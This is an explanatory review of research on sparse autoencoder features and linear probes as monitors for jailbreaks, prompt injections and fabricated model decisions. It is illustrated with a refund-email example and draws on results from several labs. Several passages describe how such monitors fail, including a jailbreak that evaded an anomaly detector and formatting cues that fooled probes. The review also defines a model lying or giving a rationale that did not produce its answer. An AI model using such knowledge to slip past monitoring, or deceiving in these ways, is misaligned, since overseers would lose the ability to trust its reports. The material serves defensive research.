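# Sparse autoencoder features as detectors of manipulated inputs and fabricated decisions in language models

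## What sparse autoencoder features are and how one becomes a detector

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal activity into a large number of separate signals, called features. People can match many of these features to a concept, such as a city, a programming error or a harmful request. Researchers developed SAEs to study how language models work, but they proposed using them for monitoring early on. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) lists several things that a good set of features would allow, including monitoring a network for the activation of a specific feature.

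Suppose a company uses a language model to handle refunds. The model processes a customer's email, approves the refund, and writes that the item arrived damaged and that the customer asked within 30 days. The company may want to know whether something in the email manipulated the model, such as hidden text with an instruction to approve, and whether the damage and the date are the real reasons for the approval. The email and the written answer may not settle either question. The model's internal activity might contain evidence on both, and a program monitoring it could stop the payment until a person reviews the case.

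### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Qwen3-8B, one of the models for which the Qwen Team released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), has 36 layers, each of which computes 4,096 numbers per token.

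The individual numbers in a model's activations are hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues describe one unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units. If so, concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and the task is to find them.

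An SAE looks for them by turning an activation h into a much longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilding h from z. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, write the two steps as follows:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the value of one feature. The matching row of W_enc sets the direction to which the feature responds, the bias b_enc sets how strong the match must be, and σ is a function that turns most entries into zeros. The matching column of W_dec is what the feature adds to the rebuilt activation ĥ. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

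loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The squared distance between h and ĥ is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty, which keeps the number of features active at a time low, and λ sets its weight. Training therefore finds whatever directions help to rebuild activations from few features. No term in the loss refers to manipulation, lying or any other concept, so people work out afterwards what those directions respond to.

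In a toy example, the activation has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the SAE has three features. The encoder rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the biases are −0.5, −1.2 and −1.0. Multiplying each row by h and adding the bias gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and 1.2 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 1.0. If σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the features are z = (1.5, 0, 1.0). Features 1 and 3 fire, meaning their values are above zero. If the decoder uses the same three directions and no bias, the rebuilt activation is 1.5 × (1, 0) + 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.1, 0.8), which is close to the original (2, 1). The reconstruction error is 0.05, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.25.

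ReLU is one of several choices for σ. TopK keeps only the k largest values for each token, and JumpReLU sets values to zero unless they pass a threshold that the SAE learns in training. One motive for these alternatives is that the sparsity penalty also shrinks the values of features that should fire, a side effect described in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists about ten further variants. The choice can determine whether a detector fires. In the toy case, TopK with k = 1 keeps feature 1's value of 1.5 and drops feature 3's value of 1.0, so feature 3 no longer fires on the same activation.

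Real SAEs are far bigger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a given token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the features did not capture a sizeable part of the model's activity.

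### How a feature gets its label

The features of a newly trained SAE have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers look at the text it fires on. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on a misspelled variable in a short Python program. In further tests, it also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on a division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. They concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code.

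Labeling millions of features by hand is impractical, so a second language model usually writes the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that does this. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model under study and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they took 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked the tokens that activated it, and asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for a short description. They estimated the cost at $200 per million features.

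A feature's label is a guess, and Lamsiyah and colleagues explicitly treat it as a hypothesis to test. Researchers usually test a label by giving it to a language model with some new snippets and having the model predict where the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues call the test detection when the model judges whole snippets, and fuzzing when it judges whether the tokens marked in a snippet are the ones on which the feature fires. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which two language models each write labels and test the other's. The test includes snippets on which the feature is inactive but a closely related feature fires. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead has the testing model use a label of at most 20 words to sort documents by how strongly the feature fires on them.

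Labels can be wrong in ways that matter for an alarm, for example by being too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", for which a label covering every use of "stop" still earned a high score. Labels also depend on which snippets they are written from. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from the strongest examples tend to be specific but miss much of what the feature responds to, while labels written from examples of all strengths can become too vague to mean anything.

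More seriously, examples of a feature firing do not show when it should have fired and did not. A feature for harmful requests, for example, may fire on all such requests or only on some, as Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had a language model write ten new texts similar to those that activate a feature, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Of 1,347 features whose labels had scored 0.9 or better on the standard test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for genuine activating texts, so poor imitations do not explain the result. Most well-labelled features did better, but a good label score does not show that a feature is reliable enough to serve as an alarm.

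### The two things to detect

A manipulated input is text written to make a model act against its rules or its user. It comes in several forms. A jailbreak rewords a harmful request so that a model trained to refuse it complies. Assogba and colleagues divide jailbreaks into wrappers, which place the original request inside a template, and rewrites, which paraphrase or replace it. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model processes, such as the refund email or a tool's output. A backdoor trigger is a phrase or pattern that sets off behaviour someone planted in the model during training.

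A fabricated decision is an answer or a stated reason that does not come from the knowledge or reasoning it claims to rest on. The refund case can go wrong in three ways:

- **A lie or a concealed motive.** The model has the information that the 30 days have passed and writes the opposite, or it approves the refund for a reason that it leaves out of its explanation.
- **An answer with no knowledge behind it.** The model states a delivery date that appears nowhere in the email or the company's records, and which it had no other way of knowing.
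- **A rationale that did not produce the answer.** The item was damaged and the customer did ask in time, but the model would have approved the refund without either fact, perhaps because the email was long and polite.

Manipulated inputs are easier to label because researchers can make them. Someone who inserts a hidden instruction into an email knows that it is there, whatever the model does next. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test on recorded runs of AI agents in which the attack cases contain an injection, even though the agent did not carry out the injected action. Some cases are still borderline, such as a customer who pleads and exaggerates, but in most test sets the way the text was made determines its label.

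Researchers cannot label a fabricated decision from its text alone. The sentence "the item arrived damaged" reads the same whether it is an honest report, a guess or a lie. Calling it a lie requires evidence that the model had contrary information, and calling it a guess requires knowing what information the model had. To show that a rationale did not produce an answer, a researcher has to change the facts, for instance by deleting the mention of damage from the email, and see whether the decision changes. Researchers can get labels more easily by instructing a model to lie, but a detector built on those lies may not work on lies the model tells without instruction.

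The same difficulty affects features with promising names. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned readers not to make too much of them, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying are different things. A feature that fires on descriptions of deceit could fire on a customer's complaint about a dishonest courier even when the model's own answer is truthful.

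### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each case a score and flags the case if the score is above a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of real cases it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Suppose a test set contains 100 manipulated emails and 900 harmless ones, and the detector flags 80 of the manipulated ones and 45 of the harmless ones. Its detection rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 5%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

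Because the two rates move together, researchers often report AUROC, which does not depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random real case above a random harmless one. If two manipulated emails score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six possible pairs. The manipulated email has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

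### Four ways to build one

The simplest design puts a threshold on one labelled feature. An engineer searches the labels for something like "instructions to ignore earlier instructions", records the feature's values on harmless traffic, and picks a threshold that few harmless texts exceed. This requires no examples of attacks, and anyone who receives an alert can see which concept and token caused it. The threshold should usually be well above zero, because Templeton and colleagues found that features fit their labels closely when they fire strongly and become less specific as the value falls. For example, their Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. But the detector depends on a single feature, with the gaps that Tian and colleagues measured.

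A detector can instead combine a few features, which a researcher picks using labelled examples. Usually, a small classifier learns a weight for each feature. *Qwen-Scope* uses no classifier. To detect toxic language in English, the Qwen Team counted how often each feature fired on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts. They kept between one and ten features with the largest difference, and flagged a new text if any of these features fired on any token. On 1,000 further texts, the best layer reached an F1 above 0.90 in both models tested. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, which is the share of flagged texts that are really toxic. Half of those test texts were toxic, and precision falls when toxic texts are rarer. Toxicity is also easier to detect than manipulation in one respect, because toxic text tends to contain toxic words, while a prompt injection can read like a polite business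 email.

The third design is an SAE probe on all the features, a classifier that learns one weight for every feature in the dictionary from labelled examples. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* applies it to prompt injection, using a small model, Gemma-2-2B, as a monitor separate from the agent. Gemma-2-2B processes the record of the agent's run, and probes on its layer-12 features estimate whether the run contains an injection. A positive weight means that a larger feature value makes the probe more likely to predict an injection. An outside monitor can work for manipulated inputs, because any capable model that processes the email might detect the hidden instruction. It is less promising for fabricated decisions, where the evidence concerns the agent's own knowledge.

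The main alternative to all of these is a linear probe, which learns its weights directly on the raw activation h, without an SAE. It computes w·h + b and flags the case if the result is high. In the toy SAE, feature 3 fires exactly when 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ is greater than 1.0, which is the same rule that a linear probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1.0 would apply. But a probe learns its direction from labelled examples of manipulation, whereas an SAE learns its features' directions by reconstructing activations. Because an SAE computes every feature from h, it cannot add information. Any advantage over a probe must come from presenting the information in a more useful form, such as one that people can read or that a classifier can learn from with fewer examples.

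Linear probes and SAE probes both need examples of the thing they are meant to catch. An anomaly score does not. It describes harmless traffic and flags whatever looks different. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) includes a very simple version, which counts the features that fire on a new input but never fired on trusted data. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, developed a more elaborate one:

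1. Compute the SAE features for a large set of safe examples, about 206,000 per model in their experiments.
2. Sort the examples into clusters with similar features, and record the average of each cluster.
3. Keep only the features that fire most often on safe data.
4. For a new case, find the nearest cluster and add up the differences between the case and the cluster's average on the features kept. A large total means an unusual case.

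They tested this on requests for harmful content, hateful language and a pool of eight kinds of attack. On five models with 8 billion or more parameters, the anomaly score's AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.94, while a linear probe trained with unsafe examples scored between 0.97 and 0.99. The gap is much wider at a fixed false alarm rate. On Llama 3 8B, the anomaly score had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 46% of unsafe cases at a false alarm rate of 5%, against 91% for the linear probe. It is also unclear whether the SAE contributed much. A standard statistical model of the raw activations, fitted to the same safe data, had an average AUROC of 0.903 across the five models, compared with 0.904 for the feature-based score. The approach is appealing because it assumes nothing about what an attack looks like, but a harmless email on an unfamiliar subject can look just as unusual as an attack.

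### From tokens to a whole text

A feature has a value on every token, but the company needs one verdict per email. Pooling reduces these values to one, and the two common methods are to take the last token's value or the maximum over all tokens. If a feature has the values 0, 1.0 and 0 on three tokens, the last-token value is 0 and the maximum is 1.0. *Qwen-Scope* uses the maximum for its toxicity detector. Chen and colleagues use the final token of the model's response, so their detector can run only after the model has answered.

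Each method has its own weakness. Reading the feature at the last token can detect an injection in the middle of a long email only if the model has carried that information forward to the end. Taking the maximum over all tokens can catch a single suspicious phrase anywhere, but a single wrong firing can also cause a false alarm. If a feature fires wrongly on one harmless token in 10,000, and the errors are independent, an email of 2,000 tokens will set off a false alarm about 18% of the time. A threshold that works on short messages may therefore produce too many false alarms to be useful on long documents.

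Pooling also affects comparisons between SAE probes and linear probes. An SAE probe that uses every token has an advantage over a linear probe that uses only the last one, regardless of how good the features are. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) in which the apparent advantage of pooled SAE probes shrank once the probes on raw activations could also combine information across tokens. They add that pooling alone cannot explain why studies disagree about the value of SAE probes, because the studies also use different models, data and feature selection methods.

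## The case for using features as alarms

The main argument for features is that people can read them. If a linear probe flags a refund email, the company gets a score and has to guess what produced it. A detector built on labelled features can also show which concepts raised the score and where they occur in the email. An engineer can then see why a harmless email set off the alarm and change the detector. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an interface of this kind for telling AI-written text from human writing. It lists the most influential features next to each verdict, with each feature's label, how much it changed the verdict, and how often it occurred in each class of the training data. It also highlights the tokens on which each feature fires.

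Supporters also expect features to work better on new formats. If a feature represents a concept, it should fire whether the concept appears in English, Korean or computer code. Templeton and colleagues found some support for this in Claude 3 Sonnet, where features from SAEs trained only on text also responded to images. One feature fired both on general discussion of security vulnerabilities and on code that contained one. An SAE trained on enough discussion of prompt injection might therefore have a feature that fires on a real injection, even in an unfamiliar form. Templeton and colleagues called their observations very preliminary and warned against inferring too much from them.

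The other attraction is that an SAE learns its features without labeled examples. Attackers keep inventing new methods, and a company may have no examples of the next one. An engineer could still choose a feature by the description attached to it, or flag cases in which the feature activations look unusual.

### Anthropic's classifiers for bioweapons prompts

Anthropic tested the first two of these hopes in 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. (SAEs are a form of dictionary learning.) They compared SAE probes with linear probes on the middle layer of two models, a small research model and Claude 3 Sonnet. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test sets included other synthetic prompts and one human-written set.

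Features had the clearest advantage on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. On these prompts, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the linear probe. The gap was smaller on the original prompts. In one example, a biology student asks a harmless question about pneumonia. The linear probe's classification changed when the question was full of shorthand and misspellings, but the SAE probe's classification did not.

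SAE probes outperformed linear probes on every synthetic set only when they used maximum pooling, which takes each feature's maximum over all tokens. On the human-written prompts, last-token probes did better than maximum pooling, and in Claude 3 Sonnet the linear probe was slightly ahead of the SAE probe. The researchers were not sure why, but they suggest that the classifier may fit peculiarities of the synthetic data because maximum pooling gives it about 100 times as many active features per prompt. They had also trained the SAEs on extra biology text, training that a general-purpose SAE would lack. This improved the results on every set except the human-written one, which is probably the closest to real traffic.

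The study is stronger evidence for readability. The researchers looked at the features with the largest weights in the SAE probe and at the text that made them fire. One feature pushed the probe strongly towards classifying a prompt as harmless, and it fired on instructions for academic formatting, such as a request for 2,000 words with headers in italics. It fired on 10–15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless, so the cue worked in the probe's training data. It would fail elsewhere, because formatting has nothing to do with whether a request is dangerous.

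To test how badly it would fail, the researchers made 900 new prompts by writing three versions of each of 300 harmful prompts, each with a different formatting request added. Both probes had rated the original prompts as very likely harmful, but they rated almost all the new ones as harmless. The linear probe had therefore learned the same false cue, although nobody could have read it from the probe's weights. When the researchers searched for weak points using the raw activations with the largest weights, they found polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which rarely fooled either probe. Readable features can thus expose a flaw in any detector trained on the same data, including one that does not use an SAE.

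Correcting the flaw was harder than finding it. When the researchers removed the formatting feature and retrained the SAE probe, its performance fell on the synthetic sets where the cue was common and did not change on the human-written set. Some loss is expected, since the cue does predict the labels in those synthetic sets. Adding harmful prompts that also ask for academic formatting might work better. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers of malicious prompts, whose training data can contain the same kind of shortcut.

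Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the part of each activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. It performed about as well as the others, which complicates the idea that the useful information is in the features. They suspect that traces of the features remain in that part because the sparsity penalty shrinks feature values, but they did not investigate further. They presented all of this work as preliminary and cautioned that raw activations are a strong baseline, and may be the better choice when performance matters more than the specific benefits of features.

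### Rules short enough to read

A detector with hundreds of weighted features is hard to read even if every feature has a good label, so Bricken and colleagues also tried decision trees, which classify an input with a few yes-or-no questions. One simplified tree used only three features, the first of which fires on mentions of dangerous pathogens. The trees were less accurate than the ordinary SAE probes, but trees built on features did better than trees built on raw activations.

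Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, take this further by turning the whole detector into a short logical formula. For each feature, they record whether it fires on the last token, on at least one token, and on at least two tokens. They rank these yes-or-no values by how much the rate of "yes" differs between the two classes. For example, if a feature fires on at least one token in 60% of manipulated emails and 10% of harmless ones, that value scores 0.5. Software then searches for a formula that combines a few of the highest-ranked values with AND, OR, NOT and XOR (exactly one of two). A formula for refund emails might flag a message if a feature for instructions to an AI fires and a feature for quoted examples does not.

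Across 24 classification tasks on the model Gemma-2-9B, the formulas used an average of 3.8 features and had a mean accuracy of 80.49%, compared with 81.66% for SAE probes with about 16,000 features. However, the formulas could draw on every layer and token, while the SAE probes used only the last token at one layer. Under the same restriction, formulas with up to five logical operations were 7.64 percentage points less accurate than the SAE probes. The best probe on raw activations was also more accurate than the formulas.

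Short formulas take less computation because the monitor computes only the features they use. Spanioli and David ran 1,000 such formulas alongside a model, which kept 97–98% of its normal speed. A company could therefore run a separate alarm for each kind of manipulation it knows about. How readable the formulas are still depends on the feature labels, which come from a public database and are not used to choose the formulas.

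Features may also help determine when a monitor should interrupt a response. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses them to check a response while the model is still writing it, without training data that has labels for each token. In the paper's examples, the chosen features fire on the harmful phrases and seldom elsewhere, while a guard model trained with token labels intervenes too early. There are too few examples to establish a false alarm rate.

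### Detecting attacks without examples of attacks

Anthropic's probes and the *GateWatch* formulas all need labelled examples of what they are meant to detect. In 2026, Chen and colleagues at ETH Zürich developed an anomaly score designed to work without them. It relies on what they call local sparsity, the observation that similar cases tend to share a small set of active features. Coding questions might share one set and cooking questions another. If so, a few numbers are enough to describe what is normal for each kind of case, and an attack should stand out.

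The score measures how far a new response is from the nearest group of similar safe examples, counting only the features that fire most often on safe data. The safe examples include maths problems, code and general instructions. Depending on the model, Chen and colleagues used 50 to 200 groups and kept between 25 and 400 of the SAE's 16,384 features. For a response with feature values z, whose nearest group has the average μ, the formula is

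score = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ|

where the sum covers only the features kept. Suppose there are three such features, the group's averages are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, and the new response has the values 2.3, 0.4 and 3.0. The score is 0.3 + 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.4. With a threshold of 2.0, the detector flags the response, mostly because of the third feature.

Mahalanobis distance is an important comparison because it needs no SAE. It measures how far a raw activation is from the average safe activation, giving less weight to directions in which safe activations vary a lot. The table also includes a supervised classifier trained with unsafe examples. Chen and colleagues call it a linear probe, but this report calls it an SAE probe because its inputs are SAE features. The detection rates are at a false alarm rate of 5%.

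| Model | AUROC, feature score | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, SAE probe | Detection rate, feature score | Detection rate, Mahalanobis | Detection rate, SAE probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.993 | 68% | 46% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.972 | 46% | 41% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.993 | 43% | 46% | 96% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.843 | 0.990 | 54% | 42% | 95% |
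| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.901 | 0.983 | 26% | 64% | 94% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.756 | 0.982 | 29% | 26% | 88% |

The gain over Mahalanobis distance is small. The feature score has the higher AUROC on five of the six models, but it averages 0.881, compared with 0.870 for Mahalanobis distance. The average detection rate is about 44% for both methods, and on Gemma 4 the feature score catches less than half as many unsafe cases. Chen and colleagues also built a more elaborate version that learns a separate set of features for each group. Its average detection rate is 57%, but a Gaussian mixture, another standard statistical model fitted to raw activations, reaches 56%.

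Features look better when labelled attacks are available. On all six models, the SAE probe detected more unsafe cases than a linear classifier on raw activations. On Llama 3, for example, it detected 91% and the linear classifier 75%, although a small neural network on raw activations also reached 91%. The SAE probe's bias term, a constant added to the weighted sum, may explain part of its advantage over the linear classifier. Without it, the probe fell below the linear classifier on every model, and Chen and colleagues do not specify whether the linear classifier had a bias term.

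It is also doubtful whether a company with no examples of attacks could get the results in the table. Chen and colleagues used AUROC to choose the number of groups and the number of features to keep, and AUROC cannot be computed without unsafe cases. On Ministral, the AUROC was 0.914 with 50 groups but about 0.77 with 25 or 100. On Qwen3, keeping only 25 features reduced it to 0.38, which is worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector in the same way, so the comparison between the two detectors is fair, but neither result shows what a company could achieve without attacks to test on.

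Unfamiliar harmless text also causes false alarms. Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two sources that were absent from the safe examples: everyday sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help. The AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe cases, the detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless ones.

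A small amount of labelled data largely fixes this. A single threshold suits some groups much better than others. On Llama 3, the threshold was above every safe score in 71 of 98 groups but flagged more than half of the safe cases in another seven. Chen and colleagues used labelled examples to rescale the score within each group, which works because unsafe cases and new harmless cases mostly fall into different groups. With labels for 1% of each, the AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986, and the false alarm rate on the new sources fell to 4.1% or less.

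One per cent here amounts to roughly 3,100 unsafe examples and 540 new harmless ones. A company with that many labelled attacks could train a supervised probe instead. In the same test, the probe detected 90% of unsafe cases on average, compared with 86% for the rescaled feature score and 94% for the elaborate version. Smaller samples also helped, and about ten examples of each kind brought the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.89. But the calibration examples came from the same two new sources as the test cases, so harmless emails from a third source could still set off many false alarms.

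The anomaly score also loses much of the readability that makes features attractive. Within a typical group, safe and unsafe cases activate almost exactly the same features, but at different strengths. An alert about the refund email would probably show unusual values for some common features rather than a feature for hidden instructions, which would give the reviewer little information to work with.

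Chen and colleagues tested the detector against an automated jailbreak that keeps adjusting its text until the model complies. The jailbreak succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3, and the detector flagged none of them, even though the attack was not designed to avoid detection. The researchers do not claim the method is robust against such attacks, and they advise against replacing supervised methods with unsupervised ones.

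### A commercial deployment at Rakuten

Some evidence comes from a product in use. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a personal-data detector for Rakuten, a large Japanese technology company. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from users' messages before its AI agents processed them. Goodfire calls the detector the first known case of a business using SAEs to safeguard language models.

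The detector runs each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model separate from the one that answers the user. An SAE with 32,768 features encodes the activations at layer 12, and a classifier predicts whether each token belongs to one of the four kinds of personal data. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Goodfire trained it only on synthetic messages, in English and Japanese, to protect users' privacy, and then tested it on real ones.

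The SAE probes kept more of their detection rate on real messages than probes on raw activations did. This is better evidence that features carry over to new data than Anthropic's result on translated prompts, because it comes from real users' messages. However, the raw-activation probes did better on English-only synthetic data, so part of the SAE probes' advantage may come from Llama being weaker in Japanese. A smaller language model that Goodfire trained for the task also found as many items with exactly the right boundaries as the SAE probe did, and more items when partial matches counted.

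Goodfire also compared the SAE probe with model judges, which are language models prompted to find the personal data themselves. The probe had an F1 of 96%, while Llama 3.1 8B as a judge had 51%. Larger judges performed about as well as the probe, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. These savings are a reason to use probes in general, not SAE probes in particular, since a probe on the same small model's raw activations would be just as cheap.

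The researchers had not expected SAE probes to generalise better than probes on raw activations, because earlier work, including a negative result from Google DeepMind, had found no such advantage. They suggest that their task involved a larger change in the data, and that their relatively small SAE may have helped. In a reply to the DeepMind researchers, Sam Marks disputes that such tests show whether SAEs represent concepts well. He expects that even probes on a perfect set of features might not generalise much better than ordinary probes. If he is right, poor probe results are not a reason to give up on SAEs, but an alarm needs more than good features to work well.

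Goodfire has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells interpretability tools, including a product introduced in *Goodfire Ember* (Balsam, Deng and colleagues, 2024), and a Goodfire sales page uses the Rakuten deployment to promote that product. The researchers describe the features behind the probe as very interpretable but do not report the interpretability results, so the deployment adds little evidence that a readable alarm is useful in practice.

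Personal data is also a simpler target than manipulation. A phone number is visible in the text, people can agree on where it starts and ends, and users rarely try to disguise it. But the same words can be harmless or an attack depending on where they come from. "Approve this refund" is an ordinary instruction from a manager, but a prompt injection when a customer hides it in an email.

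## The case for plain linear probes instead

A company that already has labelled examples of manipulated emails can train a linear probe on them instead of using an SAE. Researchers who favour this approach argue that the probe will be cheaper and more accurate, so an SAE needs some other advantage to justify its use.

Linear probes take little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on defending models against jailbreaks, estimates that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, as a classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's work on probes for its own commercial models.

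An SAE takes more computation to run than a probe but much less than a second model. Computing all 65,536 features of a *Qwen-Scope* SAE for Qwen3-8B takes about 537 million operations per token, while a linear probe on the same layer takes about 8,000. The model itself performs roughly 16 billion operations per token, so the added computation alone seldom rules out an SAE. A company also has to train the SAE unless a public one exists for its model. Accuracy is a more important argument for probes.

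### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs and wanted to know whether they were useful in practice. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test on Gemma 2 9B in which detectors had to recognise requests with harmful intent. They chose the task partly because they thought SAEs might do well on it. They expected a linear probe to win on familiar prompts, since it learns from labelled examples. But a probe has thousands of weights and can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A detector limited to a few SAE features would have to rely on the main concepts, so they expected it to work better on new kinds of prompts.

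The researchers trained the detector on harmful requests from a collection called HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They added four jailbreaks to harmful requests, including role-play prompts and a machine-generated string of text. A request kept its "harmful" label even if the jailbreak worked, so the detector had to recognise what the user wanted, not whether the model would refuse. They also wrote harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as asking the model how many words a dangerous request contained, or putting the request in a numbered list and telling the model to ignore that item.

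This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kind. Another 3,850 examples from other datasets tested the detectors under distribution shift. One of these datasets contains prompts that sound toxic but are harmless. The test examples also included two jailbreaks absent from the training data and two new harmless tasks: repeating a request in capital letters and listing synonyms for its key words.

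The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 on the shifted ones. Single features did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Sets of about 20 features fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on the validation examples but, contrary to what the researchers had predicted, did distinctly worse on the shifted ones.

Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs did worse than the linear probe because Google had trained them on general text rather than chatbot conversations. Further training on chat data closed about half of the gap, and training new SAEs entirely on chat data did about as well. The best single feature from the improved SAEs came close to the linear probe in some cases, but the probe still did better. They also cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

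Linear probes for harmful intent are not always this close to perfect. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), their AUROC was above 0.9 on both familiar and held-out data. As with the anomaly score from ETH Zürich, the detection rate can be low even when the AUROC is high. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives the example of a classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that detected only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false alarm rate.

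### What the reconstruction leaves out

Smith and colleagues then tested whether the SAE had discarded useful information. They trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activation ĥ in place of the original activation h. If e is the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, then a probe with weights w computes

w·h = w·ĥ + w·e

A probe on ĥ can use only the first term on the right, so it misses any evidence of harmful intent in the error. The table shows how much worse it performs than a probe on the original activations.

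| SAE | Training examples | Validation examples | Shifted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these differences are in AUROC, the probe on reconstructed activations scored about 0.95 or 0.96 on the shifted examples. The SAE kept nearly all the information needed to separate familiar prompts but lost some of the information that worked on new ones.

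This can happen in the toy SAE if the activation has a third number, which rises when an email contains a hidden instruction. Suppose no feature responds to that number or helps to rebuild it. The activations (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0.7) then produce the same feature values, and the SAE rebuilds both as (2.1, 0.8, 0), leaving the 0.7 entirely in the error. A linear probe on the activation can detect the hidden instruction by putting a positive weight on the third number, but a classifier that uses only the features cannot detect it, however many labelled examples it is trained on.

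Training does little to prevent such gaps. An SAE's training loss depends on the average reconstruction error, so leaving out a rare or weak pattern raises the loss very little, even if that pattern is the only sign of an attack. Real SAEs usually miss only part of a pattern, though. The pattern may change some feature values slightly while most of the evidence remains in the reconstruction error.

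The DeepMind result does not prove that the evidence was missing from the rebuilt activations. The probe may have learned a direction that worked on the training examples but failed on the new ones, even though a better direction was available. Training a second probe on rebuilt activations from the shifted examples could settle this. If that probe also did worse than one trained on the original activations, the evidence was missing. An SAE probe could also do somewhat better than a probe on ĥ, because it can give each feature any weight, while a probe on ĥ has to weight each feature by how well its decoder direction lines up with w.

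### A test on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes on 113 datasets, including ones for recognising spam, hate speech, fake news and front-page headlines. This is a broader test than a single task, which cannot show that linear probes are better in general. Two of the researchers also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

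For each dataset, the researchers trained SAE probes on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. They also trained five standard kinds of classifier on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B, including logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. They then imagined an engineer who tries every method, keeps the one with the best validation score and uses it on new data. If SAE probes are useful, this engineer should get better results when they are among the methods tried.

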